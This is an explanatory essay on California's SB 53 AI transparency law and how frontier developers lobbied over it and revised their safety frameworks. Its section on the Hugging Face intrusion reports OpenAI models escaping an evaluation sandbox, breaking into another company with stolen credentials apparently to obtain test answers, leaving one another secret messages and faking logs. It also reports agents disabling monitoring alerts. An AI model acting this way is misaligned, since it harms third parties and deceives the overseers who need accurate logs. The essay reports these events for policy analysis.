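Each company earns more by staying silent, whatever the other does. A company that publishes anyway, out of principle or for its reputation, loses $5 million. A law that makes both publish cuts that loss to $2 million but leaves its rival $5 million worse off. Together the two companies earn less than if both had stayed silent, so the case for the law depends on what the public gains from the information.

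In practice, SB 53 probably changed the balance less than this. Anthropic noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted approaches similar to its own, so those rivals were already doing much of the work. The law mainly made it harder for them to stop. SB 53 also equalizes only the minimum that developers must disclose. A developer that publishes frank, detailed assessments still reveals more than one that publishes a vague summary, and it may still lose business as a result. This is a good reason to require more detail, as Anthropic requested.

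The example also shows why critics were suspicious. The law raises the rival's costs, which benefits the company that already makes disclosures, whether that company supports the law for safety or for profit.

### The accusation of regulatory capture

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company or industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often at competitors' expense. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

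Sacks was replying to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and urged AI companies to be open about what they were building, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. At least one startup investor, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

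Amodei (2025) gave the fuller reply a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that SB 53 exempted any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

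Amodei overstated the exemption, because smaller frontier developers still have some duties. His point about customers answers only part of the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic has good reason to protect startups that buy access to Claude, but less reason to protect those that train competing models, which are the ones a capture strategy would target.

### What the law cost Anthropic and its competitors

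SB 53 placed only a small burden on Anthropic. The company said the law formalized practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Its safety policy had been public since 2023, and it issued detailed system cards with its models. The law's new burdens were mostly a framework that met the statute's terms, confidential summaries for the state, and the risk of a fine. The maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.014 percent of a year's revenue at the $7 billion annual rate Amodei gave in October 2025.

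SB 53 costs most startups nothing, because they don't train models large enough to be covered. Any that did would have only the basic duties, so the law seems unlikely to keep new competitors out of the market.

Companies that have just passed $500 million in revenue have the best grounds for complaint. If the heavier duties took ten employees at $400,000 each, the total of $4 million a year would be 0.8 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold and less than 0.06 percent for Anthropic in October 2025. Larger companies therefore have an advantage, but a company with half a billion dollars in revenue is unlikely to fail because of it.

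Anthropic's record in 2024 also weakens the claim that it was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation. It refused to support SB 1047 as written, and most of the changes it asked for would have made that bill less burdensome. If it shaped SB 53, it probably made that bill less burdensome too. SB 53 still involves a milder kind of regulatory capture, because it made the established companies' own practices the legal standard, so those companies need to change the least.

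Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House role. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports his warning that a regulatory agency for AI would leave models in long queues for testing and approval, and would handicap the United States against China. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favor their smaller competitors. He noted that many of the rules it had backed exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs. Kahn sided with Amodei, but conceded that restaurant chains comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do.

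SB 53 does not create any such queue. A developer can release a model on the day it publishes its transparency report, without anyone's approval. Sacks has a stronger case against what Anthropic might want next. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that third parties decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. In a separate policy framework, Anthropic mentions licensing evaluators and testing for catastrophic risk as functions that Congress might give to a federal regime. Such rules could cost a small developer far more than SB 53 does. Anthropic says that smaller developers should be spared unnecessary burdens, but that would depend on exemptions that nobody has written yet.

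### The compliance framework and the abandoned pledge

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). On 19 December, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. The framework describes how the company tests models against a tiered scale of capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights, and how it responds to incidents.

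The RSP remained a separate, voluntary policy. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) argued that because SB 53 had made transparency practices mandatory, these commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" when models become more capable or competition intensifies.

Two months later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped one of the best-known commitments in the RSP. In earlier versions, the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a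 strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched their precautions.

The original pledge was weaker than many people believed. From its second version, in October 2024, the RSP had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund also stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. They still worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, although they ended up with a more positive view of the rewrite as a whole.

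Anthropic's main justification was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the old policy. Giving his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the corresponding protections in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. He did not think Anthropic should do that while others continued.

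Both accounts support the premise of the level-playing-field argument, that a company struggles to keep a burdensome promise its rivals have not made. They also show a limit of SB 53. By February 2026 the law required Anthropic's large competitors to publish their safety frameworks but not to match Anthropic's safeguards, so the pressure on those safeguards remained.

### What SB 53 required Anthropic to publish

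SB 53's duty to publish and justify material changes applies only to a developer's frontier AI framework. Anthropic had designated the Frontier Compliance Framework, not the RSP, as that document, so dropping the pledge triggered the duty only if it also changed the compliance framework. Anthropic's December summary of that framework mentions capability tiers, safeguards, security and incident response, but no commitment to pause. Going by that summary, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to announce or explain dropping the pledge.

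Anthropic published its new Responsible Scaling Policy, a changelog and a long explanation on the day the policy took effect, as the policy required. In April, after questions from readers, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought that appropriate. A less open company could have revised its voluntary policy without comment. It would have risked breaking SB 53 only if it kept claiming to follow the old pledge, because the law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

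Anthropic's December claim still holds if it referred only to transparency practices, but it fails for safeguard promises that a developer puts in a voluntary document, which may be its most ambitious ones. The law gives developers a reason to keep that document separate from their statutory framework, because the Attorney General can fine a company for breaking the framework but not the voluntary policy. Anthropic gave a different reason for the separation. Its RSP uses "catastrophic risk" for threats such as human extinction, whereas SB 53's definition starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries.

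The rewrite also increased what Anthropic tells the public. The company now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining why it decided to proceed. The reports also cover models used inside the company that pose significantly greater risks than its public ones, whereas the internal-use summaries under SB 53 are confidential.

If the pledge had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would have forced Anthropic to justify removing it, but could not have stopped the removal. SB 1047 would have left Anthropic just as free to rewrite its policy, but the bill would have banned unreasonably risky releases by Anthropic and its competitors, whatever their policies said.

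## OpenAI's request for a safe harbor and its later change of course

OpenAI openly opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025 it registered no position on SB 53, but it asked Newsom for a safe harbor under which California would treat a developer as complying with state law if it had joined a European or federal arrangement. It backed SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, and by August 2026 it wanted California to make the law stricter.

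### The letter against SB 1047

OpenAI sent Wiener its objections on 21 August 2024, the same day as Anthropic's letter to Newsom. In *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. He wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear threats were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that the country would be less protected if states competed for the few available experts. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He thought states should deal with narrower problems, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

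Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, although Kwon did object to giving the Attorney General and a new state board responsibility for safety protocols that dealt with weapons. Kwon did not explain what was wrong with the protocols, the audits or the shutdown requirement. Unlike Anthropic's requests, OpenAI's objection applied to any state law on the subject, so Wiener could not have resolved it by amending the bill.

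Kwon's federal alternatives imposed few duties on developers. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI, the companies' voluntary commitments, and bills to support AI research, education and the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. By March 2025 President Trump had rescinded the order, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. That month Chris Lehane, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, proposed that companies voluntarily let the institute review their models. In return, the government could protect them from liability and from state rules.

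### How the safe harbor would have worked

Lehane took a similar proposal to California on 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly. In his letter to Newsom, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, did not mention SB 53 by name. He asked the state to consider a frontier developer compliant with its requirements if the developer did either of two things:

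- signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's Code of Practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the EU's AI Act;
- entered a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the Code, and it had already committed to working with CAISI, so it would have qualified almost immediately.

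Under Lehane's wording, a developer would qualify by signing the Code, whether or not it kept its promises. If a company signed in January and in March released a model without a safeguard promised in its own framework, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million under SB 53. With the safe harbor, California would have to treat the company as compliant and leave any action to European regulators.

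The pseudonymous critic nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the proposal substitution rather than harmonization. Governments that harmonize their rules align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork, but each can still enforce its own law. Lehane was asking California to give up enforcement against any company that had signed a different agreement.

### What the Code and a federal agreement require

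SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The EU Code requires signatories to write safety frameworks and model cards but not to publish them in full, as Transformer pointed out. Under a safe harbor, Californians could therefore have lost access to much of the information SB 53 was meant to provide. The Code has some force because the AI Act behind it is binding law, but European regulators have no duty to protect Californians, and California's Attorney General can't enforce European law.

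A federal testing agreement would have been an even weaker substitute. Lehane described CAISI's evaluations as covering "national security-related capabilities", a narrower subject than SB 53's. As nomadsvagabonds noted, such agreements are voluntary, their results need not be public, and California cannot enforce them. As Lehane described them, they would not oblige a company to publish a framework, report incidents to the state or protect whistleblowers. Since he asked California to accept either arrangement, a developer could have chosen the less demanding one.

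Lehane also argued that federal and European bodies could carry out tests that "a state simply cannot do", because some require sensitive information and national security expertise. That is probably true of tests involving classified information. But SB 53 requires California to receive reports and check whether companies keep their published promises, not to test models.

The enacted law granted only a small part of OpenAI's request. If the state designates a federal standard, a developer can meet that standard instead of California's incident-reporting rules, but must still follow the rest of SB 53. Neither a company's private agreement with CAISI nor the EU Code would qualify.

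SB 53 addresses the complaint about duplication in another way. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A developer can also use its ordinary system card as the transparency report. OpenAI could therefore reuse much of what it wrote for European regulators, as long as it published the parts that California requires.

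Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could more easily bear. Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold within weeks, but his letter is weak evidence that OpenAI caused the change, because the bill already exempted smaller developers and Lehane proposed no figure.

### The comparisons with CEQA and the space race

Lehane warned Newsom against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA requires public agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them, and opponents often sue over the studies. In a post accompanying the letter, OpenAI (2025) wrote that CEQA had made it dramatically harder to build housing because its broader effects "weren't well understood".

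The comparison with CEQA does not fit SB 53. Developers do not need approval to release a model, and only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, so a neighbor or competitor cannot delay a release by challenging the paperwork. The warning that laws have unforeseen effects is reasonable, but it applies to every new law. It is a better reason to review SB 53 regularly, as the state must, than to exempt companies that sign a different document.

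He argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the space race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. Chinese developers might well ignore California's law, and the state would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets there. But their advantage would depend on how much the law burdened American companies, and OpenAI was already preparing similar documents for Europe. If modest documentation duties threatened the American lead, OpenAI's decision to sign the EU Code would have too.

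Inconsistency between states was a more serious concern. OpenAI's post referred to 1,000 state AI bills, and complying with many different frontier laws could have been expensive. In August 2025, though, no state outside California had enacted a similar law that could conflict with SB 53.

Miles Brundage, who had run policy research at OpenAI, thought the company was being "very disingenuous". Transformer quoted his complaint on X that OpenAI claimed to want federal leadership but had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". An OpenAI employee wrote privately that they were "concerned about the vibes of what we've been putting out". The company does not appear to have answered Brundage publicly at the time.

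Brundage could not know OpenAI's motives, but the record up to then supported his complaint about principles. The federal bills that Kwon had praised in 2024 would have funded institutions and research, but as he described them, none would have required developers to manage catastrophic risk. OpenAI did not publish a blueprint for a federal framework until 2 June 2026 (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

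### Whether OpenAI opposed SB 53

Accounts of OpenAI's position conflict. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company lobbied against SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI supported the bill only after Newsom signed it. By September 2026, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, was listing SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported".

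OpenAI registered no position on the bill and did not publicly oppose it, although its trade association BSA did. The strongest evidence that OpenAI opposed the bill is its August letter, because the safe harbor it requested would have released the company from nearly everything SB 53 required. Lehane made that request seven weeks before Newsom signed the bill, when it could still have led to changes. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* incorrectly places the request after the law was enacted.

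The accounts of OpenAI's private lobbying come from people with something to gain. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken both California bills. Lehane said his team had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors' offices. Newsom's spokesperson said no single stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions. Lehane had reason to exaggerate his influence and Newsom had reason to deny it, but Calvin and Lehane, who were on opposite sides, agree that OpenAI lobbied over the bill's contents.

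OpenAI therefore tried to weaken SB 53 and avoid most of its requirements, without publicly asking lawmakers to reject it. Lehane's claim of support is accurate only for the period after the signing. The Next Web reported that Calvin called that claim "a little funny".

### The subpoena to Nathan Calvin

In 2025, OpenAI also subpoenaed Calvin, who was working on SB 53 as Encode's lawyer. It demanded "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", according to The New Republic.

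When Calvin made this public in October 2025, he accused OpenAI of using its legal fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's challenge to OpenAI's restructuring, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating. That would explain questions about Encode's money and its contacts with Musk, but it poorly explains the demand for every document about SB 53, a safety bill that had nothing to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. A small advocacy group could reasonably have felt pressured by the demand, though its wording does not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone.

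### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

Little more than a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating it. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI treated it as the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities and sets out safeguards.

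The Midas Project argued that this classification required extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, and it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

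OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Calvin did not think the framework was ambiguous.

The case depends first on what the framework said before the release. If it required the safeguards for any model with high cyber capability, only a published change to the framework could remove that requirement, not an explanation in a safety report. OpenAI's good faith would be a defense against a charge of making misleading statements, but the law provides no such defense for failing to follow a framework. If OpenAI's reading was correct, the dispute is over whether its proxy tests were good enough, and SB 53 sets no standard for them.

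A spokesperson for the Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the allegation remained unproven. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 ...". The dispute showed that a developer can benefit from writing a vague framework.

### Reverse federalism

In spring 2026, OpenAI began to promote some state legislation. In April it supported a state bill to limit liability for catastrophic harm, and its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

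Lehane told Politico in May that because Congress was deadlocked, OpenAI would encourage large states to pass matching laws until they amounted to a national standard that Congress could adopt. He called this strategy "reverse federalism", though Calvin later said it seemed "kinda like normal federalism". Lehane modeled it on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws.

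OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that added mandatory third-party audits to the kind of rules California and New York had adopted. Calvin was surprised, because he had expected the company to push for a version without audits. He thought the endorsement looked like a deliberate reset after a reactive and haphazard period. A year earlier, BSA had attacked the audits proposed for SB 53.

In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that he wanted every state to adopt independent audits, reports of serious incidents, and a safety framework with published risk assessments. He still did not want states to manage major national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews, and he warned against "policy creep".

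Reverse federalism serves the same commercial interest as the safe harbor, because a company that faces matching rules everywhere needs only one compliance program. But it gives the public more, because each state keeps a law it can enforce and audits let an outsider check what the company says. The strategy also gives OpenAI a reason to resist any state that goes further. Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the company warned in August of confusion over a stricter Massachusetts bill. Lehane later said that OpenAI supported the independent audits in the legislation there. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a super PAC that sought to preempt state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*.

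### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software. The models exploited an unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test's answers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents took part.

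The intrusion was reportable only if it fit one of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Access to model weights.** The reports describe no theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights, and nobody was injured. This item does not apply.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the known damage came nowhere near the law's threshold for a catastrophe. This item does not apply either.
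- **Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its models, but again nobody was injured, so this item does not apply.
- **Deception of the developer.** This item requires no injury, and it could apply. According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

SB 53's exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not cover an agent that faked its logs during a hacking test. KQED described the exclusion too broadly when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

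The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The argument for reporting is that the models hid some of their activity while attacking a real company that nobody had told them to attack, and a more capable system that behaved this way around a power grid could do enormous damage. The argument against is that the agents seem to have been trying to get test answers, and a limited intrusion does not by itself show that mass casualties or billion-dollar losses have become more likely. The statute sets no threshold for a material increase.

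Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His view deserves weight because his office receives the reports, but he may not have known about the faked logs at the time, since METR did not publish its findings until late August. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. On the facts known by September, OpenAI probably had no duty to report, though the deception provision leaves real doubt.

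The state might also have learned something from the confidential summaries of internal-use risk assessments that OpenAI must send the office. But these can arrive months after an incident, and they are not reports of individual events.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and he has a good case. The bill did not require an injury, and its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in a way its user had not requested. But the state would still have had to show that the behavior demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so the same argument about test answers and power grids could have arisen. The bill's annual audits might have found weaknesses in the sandbox earlier, though that is speculation.

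### The call for mandatory rules

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The Next Web described OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

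On 9 September, Lehane called for mandatory national safety regulation based on models' capabilities and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and another on standards for AI auditors. He wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. As he described them, none of the four would change SB 53's incident reporting.

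The hack probably prompted the request about monitoring, but it cannot explain the whole change, because OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois audits two months earlier. OpenAI had other reasons to seek new rules. The attack had damaged its reputation, and it was already paying for expensive new safeguards that a legal requirement would make its competitors pay for too. Brundage wrote in the Guardian that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails".

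Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could form a "moat" around established developers, though he also thought they might be necessary. OpenAI had made the point about established developers itself in 2025, when it warned in a post accompanying the letter that early-stage companies often could not absorb compliance costs. To address this, Lehane proposed in 2026 to limit frontier duties to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. If California added a monitoring duty only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, most of Kimura's objection would no longer apply.

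OpenAI's proposal would still not require developers to report every break-in by their models to California's office. Lehane wanted developers to give prompt written notice to the organizations whose protected systems their models had entered. In July, that would have meant telling Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself. He supported reporting other serious incidents to the federal government but had yet to define which ones.

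### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that it had knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about its precautions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

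Bonta sued under public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53. He asked for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order requiring OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its testing, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53 allows a far larger penalty per violation, but it requires a secure test environment only if the developer has promised one in its framework.

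One of Bonta's allegations may matter more for SB 53 than the hack. He noted that OpenAI had reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so deceptively during ordinary work, OpenAI could not rely on the exclusion for evaluations, and its duty to report would depend on whether the behavior demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

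## Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, like OpenAI, registered no position on SB 53. Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had supported it. All four companies had published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and each issued a new version in the first half of 2026.

### What they said about SB 1047

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, published a table of developers' positions on both bills in *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). The table mostly paraphrases the companies. According to the table, Google opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would burden developers and stifle innovation, and that state oversight could fragment regulation. Meta lobbied against the bill because it considered the requirements too broad, especially "pre-deployment risk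 assessments and licensing". The table does not cover Microsoft.

The objection to licensing does not apply to the bill that lawmakers passed, because SB 1047 would have required a developer to assess a model before releasing it, but not to get a license. Meta can't have thought such assessments useless, because about four months after the veto it had its own framework that used risk assessments to decide who could have access to a model, according to AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025). Meta probably minded the prospect of lawsuits over its assessments more than doing them.

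Musk supported SB 1047 in a post on X, even though the bill's audits, shutdown requirement and liability would have applied to xAI if it trained a large enough model. But his support for that bill is weak evidence of xAI's view of SB 53 a year later.

### What they said about SB 53

In July 2025 Wiener wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI and other large technology companies to ask for their input on the new bill. Most executives stayed neutral, according to Project Liberty, an organization that promotes a more open internet. Its account does not list Microsoft or xAI among the recipients.

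Public neutrality is poor evidence that a company didn't try to influence the bill, since Transformer found that industry did most of its lobbying in Wiener's office. It also doesn't show that a company accepted state regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that in August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, Google and Meta were pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules.

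Meta came closest to an endorsement. Before Newsom signed the bill, Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan said the company supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation. In TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, he called SB 53 "a step in that direction", with areas for improvement. After the signing, Meta told KQED that the law was "a positive step in that direction". Cullinan's remark is more informative because Newsom could still have vetoed the bill at the time. However, Cullinan did not ask Newsom to sign it.

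In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute still listed Meta as having "no public stance" on SB 53, overlooking both remarks. Its entry for Google included the opposition of TechNet, a trade association that represents the company, but its entry for Meta left out CCIA's opposition. The institute had described CCIA as a Meta affiliate when summarizing the fight over a similar New York bill. Google and Meta should be treated the same way, since associations linked to each company opposed SB 53 and this does not establish what either company wanted.

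The institute found no public stance from xAI either. Musk's earlier post supporting SB 1047 does not establish the company's view of SB 53, because a supporter of the earlier bill might have welcomed SB 53 as progress or dismissed it as too weak. xAI did address the law in December 2025, but only to declare that it complied.

### The frameworks before and after January 2026

Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to codify voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies on severe risks from frontier models by December 2025, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. These four therefore did not get the idea of such a policy from SB 53.

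| Company | Last version before 2026 | Version issued in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 22 September 2025 | 17 April | Earlier warning levels, stronger security, a section on governance |
| Meta | February 2025 | 8 April | Loss of control, published preparedness reports |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | February | Thresholds for loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| xAI | 30 December 2025 | 30 June | European risk categories, no numerical limits |

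European rules probably account for some of these changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) observed that developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) set capability thresholds for weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added thresholds for loss of control and harmful manipulation. The manipulation threshold points to Europe in particular, because harmful manipulation is a category in the EU Code of Practice but not in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

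SB 53 may also affect Microsoft less than Google, Meta and xAI, because the law applies to the models a company trains and many of Microsoft's AI products run on OpenAI's models.

### Google's single framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page shows that version 3.0 of its framework appeared a week before Newsom signed SB 53 and remained current until April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, says that, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google does not appear to have written a separate document for regulators, and tentatively welcomes this. If Google relies on one framework for everything, the Attorney General can presumably hold it to every promise there about catastrophic risk, whereas Anthropic's pledge to pause was in a separate voluntary policy.

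But Google worded those promises loosely. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company judges whether a release is acceptable partly by looking at its rivals. Google reasons that its own release adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It can also accept less security than it recommends if the protection matches what others apply to similar models.

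The reasoning is sound for a single release, since a criminal who couldn't get help from Google's model could use the other model. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest, and SB 53 does not prevent that.

In April Google added a one-paragraph section on governance, stating that it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and has escalation procedures. The GovAI author complained that the section does not identify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. SB 53 had required large developers to describe their internal governance since January, so Google may have added the section belatedly to comply, though it gives no reason in its change log. The section might satisfy the law despite its lack of detail, since the law requires only a description.

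### Meta's new framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is more specific about who decides whether to release a model. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate the model's risk before safeguards. After reviewing the safeguards, either can demand more tests, require further precautions or approve the release.

Meta's sections on governance and transparency follow SB 53 closely without naming it. Meta plans a channel for employees to report a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, the statute's phrase. It will explain redactions as far as it safely can and give authorities summaries of the risks from models used inside the company.

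Meta goes further than California requires in some places. It promises a preparedness report with each frontier release, covering its test methods, the results for comparable models, and undesirable behavior such as scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the first such report, for Muse Spark. Meta had tested the model with and without safeguards and concluded that it lacked the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk.

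The framework also has some gaps when read against the law:

- Meta will send the internal-use summaries "as appropriate", whereas SB 53 makes them mandatory for large frontier developers.
- In April, Meta was still developing its protocol for employees' reports. SB 53 had required an anonymous channel since January, although Meta's existing whistleblower policy may have been enough.
- The three risk areas are chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. SB 53 also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.
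- Meta described the section on loss of control as new. If it was relying on its 2025 framework in January, that framework had no such section, although SB 53 covers the risk.

### xAI's two frameworks

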